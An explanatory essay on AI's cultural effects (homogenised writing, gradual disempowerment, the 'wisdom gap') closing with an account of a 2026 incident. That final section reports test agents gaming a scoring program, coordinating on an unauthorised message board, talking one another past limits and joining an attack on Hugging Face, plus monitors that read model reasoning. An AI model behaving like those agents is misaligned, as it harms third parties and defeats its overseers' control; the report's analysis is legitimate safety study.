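Homogenisation is a loss of variety across many people's work or speech, and it can happen even when each piece improves. Suppose four pupils each write a story, first alone and then with an AI assistant that tends to suggest lighthouses.

| Pupil | Alone | Mark | With the assistant | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Shipwreck | 4 | Lighthouse keeper | 6 |
| Ben | Lost dog | 5 | Lighthouse keeper | 7 |
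| Chloe | Wedding | 6 | Lighthouse keeper | 7 |
| Dev | Bank robbery | 7 | Bank robbery | 8 |

Every mark rises with the assistant, and the average goes from 5.5 to 7. One can measure variety as the share of pairs of stories whose subjects differ. The four stories make six pairs. When the pupils write alone, all six pairs differ, but with the assistant only the three that include Dev's story do, so variety falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Each parent sees a better story, and only the teacher, who reads all four, notices that three are about lighthouses.

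The loss also grows faster than the number of users. Suppose that in a large population, a share p of writers use the assistant and all end up with the same subject, while everyone else's subject is unique. The chance that two random stories match is then p × p, which is 1 per cent when 10 per cent of writers use the assistant, 25 per cent when half do, and 81 per cent when 90 per cent do. Early users therefore have little reason to notice a problem. Real writers do not copy so faithfully, but *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also found that collective diversity fell as adoption rose when all adopters shared the same assistant, even though the assistant improved individual work and saved effort.

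### Stories, festivals and metaphors

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment with results close to the lighthouse example. In it, 293 people were each asked to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some had no help, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than those by writers with no help, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which mostly meant how publishable they seemed. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

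Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured cosine similarity, which on a scale of 100 is close to 0 for texts with little in common and 100 for identical texts. Stories written with access to AI were closer to the average of their group by less than one point, but this was roughly a tenth of the range of scores for unaided stories, which was about eight points. Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI while readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

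Another concern within the cultural framing is whose style people converge on. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians', although both effects were small.

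A simple statistical program identified a writer's country correctly 90.6 per cent of the time when the writer worked without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the email, which did not ask about food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, not much better than chance. The suggestions had evidently affected more than people's choice of topic. Grammar correction was not the main explanation, because Indians' errors did not fall significantly.

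Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who used AI wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and joy. The system always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food, though participants often ignored the first suggestion. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and none written without it, which is too few to show that anyone's tastes had changed.

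People who use different AI models may still become more alike, because the models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, and put 100 of them to each of more than 70 models, 50 times per request. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Models from different companies also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "sleek, without compromising". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

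Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the 0.8 threshold means little by itself. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a form, so the program will rate them as similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a pickpocket. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two or three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than readers would infer from the original figure alone. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Jiang and colleagues now say that their comparison with unrelated answers is not a matched baseline.

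The critics' own data still show a great deal of repetition. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. They did not ask people the same question, so the result doesn't show whether models repeat themselves more than people do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does compare models with people, using product ideas. The AI's ideas were less varied than the human ones in all five data sets, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, and the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. Models' answers are probably less varied than people's, but nobody knows how large the gap is for the latest models.

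People also change what a model gives them. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. Some could use GPT-5 mini, and the researchers paid half of all participants for quality and half for originality. Most people with AI asked it for a complete draft, and these drafts were very similar, with many stories starting "I woke up". But the writers edited them, and their final texts were much more varied. Among those with AI, the people paid for originality wrote more varied texts than those paid for quality, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. They still used the AI but copied less of its text. Their writing was still less varied than that of people working alone, and experienced AI users wrote less varied texts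 than beginners, which casts doubt on the idea that people will learn to resist the pull towards similar writing.

AI can also change what people say. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took neither side. The writers chose how much to use it, so undecided people may have used it more. A second test avoids this problem by using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. It compared the students' own revisions with those of three AI models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes in much the same direction. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only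 the grammar changed this to say that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

Such changes can affect an institution's standards. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. By one analysis, AI had written or heavily edited 21 per cent of the reviews. Those reviews gave less weight to clarity and importance, and their scores were on average one point higher. Researchers who don't use AI still have to satisfy such reviewers.

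### Culture that no longer needs people

In these experiments, people still make culture with a machine's help. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if machines needed less and less human help to make it. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, which they regard as an existential risk. Their account of culture borrows from the study of evolution.

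Ideas, customs and songs spread when people copy them. Some spread because they are useful, like a recipe, and others because people have weaknesses that make them easy to draw in, as with a cult. Both kinds need people to carry them, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a culture can become, though not by much, since people have followed murderous ideologies for years before those ideologies collapsed.

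AI could remove this limit, because it can write, recommend, translate and read. Once AI systems make up a large share of both authors and audience, ideas they can easily copy will have an advantage whether or not those ideas do people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The Sydney character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

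Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce similar threats faster than people learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but no longer sets the direction. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it, and it may work against them.

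Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that would slow it down. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. They also react to what they expect, so the fear of losing control might provoke major conflict before AI could cause that loss.

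This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. Companies that gain from replacing people could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and those who refuse to use AI may lose out to those who do. Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed. The scenario is most useful as a reason to monitor how much of a culture still depends on human choices.

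### Languages, creators and labels

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Several measures exist for the milder problem of homogenisation, and most of them require a public body or a law because no writer can restore variety alone.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addresses AI's effects on culture in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. The Recommendation asks governments to examine how translation programs and voice assistants affect endangered languages and local dialects. It also encourages museums, libraries and archives to use AI to make their collections more accessible. In September 2025, the material for discussion at UNESCO's world conference on cultural policy in Barcelona included a report on AI and culture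 by independent experts. None of this binds companies, so its effect depends on what national governments do.

Some governments support models that cover smaller languages. In 2025, public universities in Switzerland released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. A local model will not help much if its developers train it on text generated by the same few commercial models. Companies could also change the defaults of existing models, which may be cheaper. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its default suggestions were Western, but it offered Indian ones once the preceding text was clearly Indian. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* found that more varied assistants help to preserve diversity.

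Farrell and colleagues expect a conflict over money between those who produce culture and those who distribute it. EU law gives producers some power. A 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy and analyse works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. A publisher can therefore refuse permission or sell it, but the law does not set a fee. Refusal can also harm a small language. If Icelandic publishers withhold their books, models will learn less Icelandic and may handle it worse. Paying for the books would do more than consent alone to support publishers and to help models learn the language.

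*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a loop in which writers adapt to AI and developers then train new models on the result. A machine-readable mark would weaken this loop by letting developers and archivists separate generated text from human writing. But the AI Act's marking duty exempts standard editing, and AI can change a text's meaning even when asked to correct grammar, so some text that most needs a mark may not get one.

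Cultural institutions can also change what they reward. Jo and Raghavan's larger trial suggests that writers using AI produce more varied work when someone pays for originality. An editor, a prize jury or an arts council can reward originality without banning AI or detecting who used it. Libel laws and peer review took sustained effort to establish, as Farrell and colleagues point out, so nobody should expect the equivalents for AI to appear without effort.

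### Whose culture to protect

Culture always changes, and some convergence is useful. Shared spelling helps strangers read each other's letters, and a clear style can help a scientist whose first language is not English. *Linguistic Monoculture* examines when shared assistance produces useful standards and when it causes an excessive loss of diversity. A simulation can show what drives the loss, but people have to decide how much loss is excessive.

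That decision is hard because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made no sense to many earlier societies. Someone who grows up with AI-written songs may prefer them, and it is not obvious that her grandparents' taste should count for more. Some cases are clearer, such as a language that nobody speaks any longer or an editing program that reversed a writer's conclusion, but they cover only part of what worries people.

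Someone must also choose whose culture to protect. The 60 Indians in the study by Agarwal and colleagues reported 18 languages between them. An Indian government that paid for a model in Hindi might protect the country from American English while putting more pressure on its smaller languages. Officials could also cite the defence of national culture as a reason to keep out ideas they dislike.

Krieger would set only the procedure for shaping a culture and leave its content open. The procedure should let everyone affected take part, keep rules open to revision and prevent anyone from holding too much power. This is sensible as far as it goes, but he also holds that ideas such as fairness, dignity and freedom no longer apply in a global network society. Without them, it is hard to explain why everyone affected should have a say. Spreading responsibility across designers, users, regulators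 and markets may also mean that no one in particular has to act.

Protecting variety would also harm some people more than others. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the weakest writers gained most from AI, while the most creative gained almost nothing. A magazine that refused all AI-assisted stories might print a more varied selection, but it would mainly turn away the writers AI had helped.

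## AI danger as a shortage of wisdom

People who see AI danger as a shortage of wisdom argue that technical power has grown faster than the judgement people need to use it, and that AI widens the gap. They doubt that we are good at making the decisions AI requires, such as how much variety in fiction to give up for better stories, or what pupils should still learn to do without help. Better-controlled AI would not remove this danger, because a system that does exactly what its owner asks can still do harm if the request is unwise.

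Suppose ten companies fish in a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by a fifth each year. If each company catches 15 tonnes a year, the stock easily recovers. Then each company buys an AI system that is very good at finding fish, and catches 30 tonnes a year. Together they now take 300 tonnes a year, and after six years about 7 tonnes are left. Better alignment would not have saved the lake, because the AI systems were already doing what their owners wanted.

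The owners may have understood all this, but any one of them who stopped would have lost money while the other nine still emptied the lake, only slightly more slowly. So in this framing, wisdom usually includes both individual good sense and the ability of many people to recognise a shared problem, agree on a response and keep to it.

### The wisdom gap

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns to change how companies design their products, calls the mismatch the "wisdom gap". Its podcast episode *What Is Humane Technology?* (2022) defines this as the gap between the complexity of the issues people face and their ability to make sense of them. The episode opens with a remark by the biologist E. O. Wilson. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap* quotes the 2012 version, in which people have "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology".

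The Center for Humane Technology's *The Wisdom Gap*, which draws on a talk by Tristan Harris, argues that technology widens the gap by making problems more complicated and weakening people's ability to understand them. For example, AI has made disinformation campaigns easier to run, and image generators let almost anyone produce a believable fake during a war. Many products also weaken people's understanding by exploiting the limits of their attention and their wish for approval. A government responding to a forged video of a massacre therefore has a harder problem than it once had, and its voters may be worse at judging the response.

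Daniel Schmachtenberger, who often speaks about this mismatch, helped found the Consilience Project, a publication on how societies make sense of events. Its *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century* applies a similar argument to democracy. Liberal democracies and markets have relied on the idea that people have equal access to good information, which requires adequate news media, schools and political debate. Scientific and technical change has made such access harder to achieve and more important.

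The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the gap between complexity and understanding. The two have no common unit, so there is no way to subtract one from the other and show that the gap is growing. The Center's examples also mostly support the argument and leave out weather forecasts and online encyclopaedias, which help people deal with complicated problems.

Life Itself cites climate change and poor mental health as evidence that wisdom has not kept up with power. Climate change is a good example, since people have burned fossil fuels for decades without dealing with the effects. But some of those who delayed action understood the problem and had money to lose. If they were the main obstacle, the remedy is to limit their influence, and more wisdom among everyone else would help only if it led people to do that.

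As a remedy, the Center for Humane Technology promotes what it calls humane technology, meaning products that respect people's psychological limits and make collective problems easier to handle. It offers an online course on the subject for designers and others. But a designer who takes the course still works for a company that needs customers, so the Center's work on incentives and policy probably matters more. In 2026 the Center added a programme on AI and what makes us human.

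### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that common ways of talking about AI weaken the standards people need to judge whether a use of AI is good. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes a question she put to Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, had been warning that people could lose control of "superhuman" AI. Vallor agreed that it was dangerous to put unreliable AI into defence systems and critical infrastructure, and that such systems urgently needed better governance, but she objected to the word "superhuman".

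Vallor argues that "superhuman" means having human qualities to a greater degree. Superman can fly, but he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do. A cheetah can outrun us, but we don't call it superhuman. In Vallor's view, AI systems have no consciousness, feelings or moral understanding, so they could only be superhuman if a human were just a versatile machine for completing tasks. She finds the same assumption in definitions of artificial general intelligence that refer to economically valuable work. People who accept the word "superhuman" for AI may accept this view of themselves without noticing.

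Vallor points out that the view of people as inefficient machines is much older than AI. Those who profit from other people's labour have encouraged it since the start of the industrial age. Labour and human rights movements resisted by insisting on dignity, justice, autonomy and respect. If we stop applying those standards, we will struggle to explain why an efficient use of AI might still be bad.

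For example, a care home might replace its staff's evening visits with a chatbot that answers at once and never forgets a grandchild's name. The residents would be better off as measured by the number of questions answered. A daughter who says her father deserves human company is appealing to something this measure leaves out.

Vallor is probably right about what the word implies but less convincing about its effects. Chess programs have played at a superhuman level for many years, and people still admire human champions. Her essay offers no evidence that the word makes readers think less of humanity. Bengio also needs some way to describe a system that can outplan the people trying to switch it off, which may not require feelings. He could keep his warning and answer most of her objection by naming the abilities he means.

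The large gains in AI capability since 2024 do little to weaken Vallor's argument, because she never measured people by the tasks they complete. She is also hopeful, and thinks AI might remind people what they value, much as the people the philosopher Albert Borgmann described in 1984 rediscovered cooking after the microwave had made it unnecessary. She would use AI for tax forms, environmental clean-up and finding evidence of corruption, and leave storytelling and art to people.

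### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV also connects AI with the industrial age. On 25 May, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced his encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII asked the state to protect workers, but he also set out employers' duties and defended workers' right to form associations.

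In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says that technology is never neutral. He asks for regulation of AI but says that regulation is not enough.

Software that ranks employees by output is not neutral, because the company that built it decided that output is what counts before any manager opened the program. If technology were neutral, only the user could be at fault, and a law against misuse might be enough. A law can ban the ranking or give employees a right of appeal, but it cannot make a manager notice that someone's output fell because his mother was dying. Legislators also rely on their own judgement to write the law, so a general shortage of wisdom would affect the regulations too.

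The Center for Humane Technology likewise denies that technology is neutral, but it means that technology amplifies forces already at work in a society, such as bias or civil conflict. If AI does only that, a fair and peaceful society could use it safely, so reformers should start with the society. They should start with whoever designs and owns a product if its designers have built their own priorities into it, because it may then do harm anywhere. The ranking software is a product of this kind, while a translation program that helps both aid workers and human traffickers is closer to an amplifier.

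Vallor reaches a conclusion similar to Leo's without appealing to religion, so one does not have to be Catholic to accept his. An encyclical does not bind governments or AI companies, but the Catholic Church runs many schools and hospitals, whose leaders can decide which AI products to buy.

### What a law could and could not do

People who think wisdom is scarce tend to support some mix of five measures. Legislators could write only part of each measure into law.

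| Measure | What a law could require | What it could not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Slower deployment | A waiting period or licence before release | That anyone uses the time well |
| Public deliberation | A citizens' assembly and a published reply from ministers | That people listen to one another |
| Education of character and judgement | Lesson time, teacher training, practice without AI | That pupils judge well |
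| Limits on concentrated power | Merger controls, or a rule that two bodies must consent | Restraint by those who still hold power |
| Refusal of some uses | A ban, or protection for employees who refuse | Refusal of uses that are legal but degrading |

Slower deployment is the easiest of these policies to specify, and some heads of AI companies now ask for a slower pace. But a delay is useful only if people use the time. For example, a one-year wait before releasing a companion app for children would help if psychologists studied the app during that year and legislators read the results.

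Public deliberation has a better record than one might expect. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens examined abortion law, which politicians had long struggled to agree on, before voters changed the constitution in 2018. That assembly had a fairly clear question, whereas an assembly on AI would have to choose among hundreds. Whoever chose the questions would greatly influence the answers.

Legal rules help least in education. Vallor complains that schools already train children to give the expected answers on tests. A ministry that wanted proof of better judgement might well introduce an exam in it, and schools would then train children to pass that exam. Teachers could instead let pupils make real decisions, such as how to spend a small budget, and live with the results. A law can set aside school time for this, but much depends on the teacher.

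Limits on concentrated power are best suited to legislation, partly because they rely so little on anyone's character. If a court and a ministry must both agree before an AI system can stop people's benefits, one foolish minister can do less damage. Vallor also suggests making tax relief for wealthy companies and investors depend on whether their activities improve health, sustainability and social trust. Parliament could pass such a law, but officials would have to choose the indicators, and companies would quickly learn how to improve the figures without improving the outcomes.

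The EU has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but legislators cannot list every use that a decent person would avoid. A hospital may be allowed to have a chatbot tell a family that a patient has died, and the family can only hope that someone there thinks this is wrong. The law could at least protect a nurse who refuses to set up the chatbot.

Most of the legal measures could appear in an ordinary AI statute, so the wisdom framing overlaps with the regulatory one. The main difference is that Vallor would first ask whether people should use the technology at all, a question Kaminski thinks risk regulation tends to skip.

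### Wisdom as an engineering task

If people are short of wisdom, perhaps AI could supply some, since it can already do many other kinds of thinking. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how to do this. He ran the competition with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and AI Impacts (2024) published winning essays that October.

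Cotton-Barratt loosely defines wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan made of clever steps can still defeat its own purpose. For example, a charity might close its shelters one by one to pay for better fundraising, until it has plenty of money but no shelters. He hopes that wise AI could give people advice they can trust about unfamiliar decisions, and that AI agents would do less damage if they were wise as well as clever.

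In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues give a more detailed account of wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve. Sometimes the values at stake have no common scale, as when someone must choose between money and a sister. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything seen before, or the calculation would take too long.

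In their account, people use strategies at two levels. The lower level consists of rules of thumb, stories about how things might turn out, and formal methods such as risk scores. These often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. People therefore also need the higher level, metacognition, which means thinking about their own thinking. They use it to notice what information is missing, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

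Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a leading cardiologist who realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case, decides that it does, and follows his advice. She might also have consulted a risk score, but she would not have learned from it that she should ask him.

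Johnson and colleagues argue that this kind of metacognition is the weak point of current AI, citing evidence that language models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. They expect wiser systems to be more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. Partial methods already exist, such as asking a model "could you be wrong?", which leads it to consider possible errors and biases, or adding a separate part that checks its answers. The argument for the larger benefits relies mainly on an analogy with people and will remain uncertain until someone builds such a system.

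Treating AI danger as a shortage of wisdom gives engineers something to work on, because they can test parts of what a wise person does, even though they cannot test whether a model is wise. For example, answers a model gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right about nine times in ten, and developers can measure that and train for it. In an essay that won $3,000, Gabriel Recchia suggested building collections of examples that teach models to detect errors and misleading statements. This work needs no access to unreleased models and could begin immediately.

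It is less clear that the result would be safe. Cotton-Barratt concedes that work on automating wisdom may simply make AI more capable, although he thinks a system's wisdom could lag behind its general intelligence unless someone works on it. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, one of the competition's 90 entries proposed ways to improve a form of reasoning that its two authors considered important for philosophy. Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge, guessed that if this succeeded, the benefit to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous capabilities.

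Another entry, *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, rejects the premise. It treats wisdom as intuition, which is easy to state but hard to justify, and argues that people must be able to check the reasons behind whatever an early, very capable AI proposes. It therefore prefers careful reasoning to wise sayings. The philosopher David Manley, another judge, similarly worried about people trusting an AI's apparently deep insights without being able to follow the argument.

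Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, expect wise AI to be easier to understand, since it would keep track of its own strategies. This is partly because they use the word "wise" differently. But they also discuss the possibility that people's explanations are stories they construct after the event. Such stories are often wrong, even if they are useful for holding people to what they have said. If a machine explained itself in the same way, a fluent explanation would not show what its reasons actually were.

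The translation also leaves out much of what made wisdom seem necessary. Most psychological theories of wisdom include concern for other people, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that even a selfish agent may often benefit from serving the common good, because it will meet the same partners again or has a reputation to protect. Suppose that cheating a partner brings £10 once and ends the relationship, while honest dealing brings £2 at each meeting. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another meeting, the two will meet ten times on average, and honest dealing will bring £20. If the chance is only 50 per cent, they will meet twice on average, and honest dealing will bring £4, less than cheating. A selfish agent powerful enough to do without its partners also gains more by cheating, and the wisdom framing is mostly about agents with too much power.

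A wise adviser would not necessarily have saved the lake either. It would have told each company that the fish would be gone in six years, which the owners could have worked out for themselves. It might usefully have helped them draft a quota agreement, but they would still have had to sign it and keep it. People who rely on such an adviser may also get less practice at judging for themselves. The survey of critical thinking among office workers weakly supports this concern.

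Treating wisdom as an engineering task also changes who must act. Vallor and the Pope address citizens, teachers, employers and governments, while the engineering version gives most of the work to AI researchers and companies. Chris Leong, another prize winner, listed four approaches to training wise AI. In one of them, a model imitates people whom the AI company considers wise, so the company would choose whose judgement the rest of us consult.

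### Nobody can measure it

It is hard to base policy on wisdom if nobody can define it. Ruthenis, whose essay won the second-largest prize, argued that wisdom still lacks a definition precise enough to work with, and proposed one based on rules of thumb for choosing among other rules of thumb. Manley liked much of the essay but thought the definition captured only one of the things wise people characteristically do.

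Psychologists have several competing models of wisdom. One describes it as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. Another focuses on the inner resources that help people cope with hardship, and a third on balancing one's own interests against those of other people and society, in the short and long term. Johnson and colleagues argue that the models agree on several skills, including intellectual humility, attention to context and the ability to combine different points of view.

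Wise people can still disagree about what to do. Two humble people may both accept that nobody knows whether AI is safe. One may want to halt development for that reason, while the other may want to continue because the danger is unproven and a halt would delay new medicines. A parliament could therefore agree that we need more wisdom and still not know whether to halt development.

Results are also a poor guide to whether a decision was wise. If a company releases a system that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, nine times out of ten there is no disaster and the decision looks wise. It would take a long series of similar decisions to distinguish good judgement from luck, and there may be very few decisions of this size.

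Defenders can answer that courts already judge things they cannot measure, such as whether a driver took reasonable care. Foolishness is often easier to recognise than wisdom, and a committee can at least ask whether anyone considered the worst outcome or consulted the people affected. This is a good defence of using wisdom as a standard in a hearing or an inquiry, but not of making a licence depend on it.

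### Too slow, and who decides

A critic might say that education, though worthwhile, is irrelevant to the next few years of AI, because character and judgement take years to develop while AI companies release new models every few months. A child who starts school this autumn, for example, will not vote for more than a decade.

Defenders mostly accept the timetable and treat it as an argument for slower deployment. Johnson and colleagues note that wisdom is not limited to a rare elite and that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. A quicker option is therefore to arrange an organisation's decisions so that people use the judgement they already have. The organisation can require a second signature, wait a week before an irreversible step, or give someone the job of arguing against the plan. OpenAI's dissenting reports on training runs are an example. These measures don't make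 anyone wiser, but they can prevent some bad decisions made in a hurry.

Paternalism is a harder problem. Saying that the public lacks wisdom raises the question of who has it. The Center for Humane Technology blames part of the wisdom gap on products that exploit our "paleolithic hardwiring", and a government minister could easily conclude that people wired this way should not be trusted to choose for themselves. Religious leaders and philosophers may also mistake their own tastes for wisdom and look down on someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot.

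Defenders of this framing can reply that ministers, philosophers and engineers have the same Stone Age emotions as everyone else, so a shortage of wisdom is a reason not to give any of them unchecked power. The remedies should therefore include public deliberation and limits on power. By the psychologists' account, people who refuse to listen to others are not wise, even if they claim to be.

This defense is persuasive as long as those who make it also accept decisions they dislike. Suppose a citizens' assembly hears from residents, nurses and families, then recommends chatbots for care homes because staff are scarce and many residents like the conversation. Vallor might think this a sad result, and she could fairly keep arguing against it. But an official who set the recommendation aside on the grounds that the citizens were not yet wise enough would prove the critics right.

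## One incident described through each framing

People have described the break-in at Hugging Face as a training fault, a possible crime, a failure of attention and a symptom of modern civilisation. Most of them relied on the same few reports, so they chose different remedies largely because they described the events differently.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives these figures, which come from an investigation by Greenblatt and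 two people from METR. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack, and the agents obtained limited private data and some login details. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

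### Models that learned to cheat

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident", a term that suggests a barrier was too weak and should be strengthened. By 26 August, the company was also describing the models as misaligned, which meant that it had to train them differently as well as contain them better.

It named four contributing behaviours: agents cheated to raise their scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The cheating is the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. In one of the main model's training runs, the rewards reinforced complicated cheating, which became more common as training went on.

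Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the incident. The test's 898 tasks included 198, or about 22 per cent, that no OpenAI model had solved before then. But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours. They had also read a description of the test online and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

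Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. One paused, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. The models had evidently learned some limits, but another agent could fairly easily persuade them to ignore them.

OpenAI also blames its own safeguards, because it ran these tests without the protections it gives customers. In a later experiment, a model compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also believes that the automatic monitors it was using in August, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors with hindsight, so the earlier ones might have done worse.

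If this description is right, the developers have to act. OpenAI has isolated its tests more strictly, extended its monitoring and paused some training. It is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. METR wants more than internal repairs and, according to The Decoder, has asked AI companies to log such incidents and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training and deployment produced the behaviour.

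People who studied the break-in closely still disagreed about how serious it was. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover (The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*), though her figure is only an impression. Both may be right, because Carreira was describing what the agents were trying to do in July, while Cotra was also thinking about later agents that could hide their tracks better.

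### A company that carried on

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was more interested in why OpenAI had let the tests continue. He opened an investigation on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he called it "reckless" to keep testing after detecting rogue behaviour and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October.

Hawley describes the problem as a company that ran a hazardous test and did not stop when it had reason to. OpenAI accepts that early signs should have triggered a faster response, but it says the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. So Hawley's claim that OpenAI "knew" is true of some employees but unproven for those in charge. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that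 the outside investigators did not determine when the company became aware of the behaviour.

Critics also complained about the limits of that investigation. OpenAI chose the seven-day period, and Hawley objected that the investigators could not question the main model. In a letter citing The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and suggested that a federal crime might have taken place. METR, however, took no payment, and its opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The complaints and METR's statement can both be true, because investigators may see everything they need to answer a narrow question that the company has chosen.

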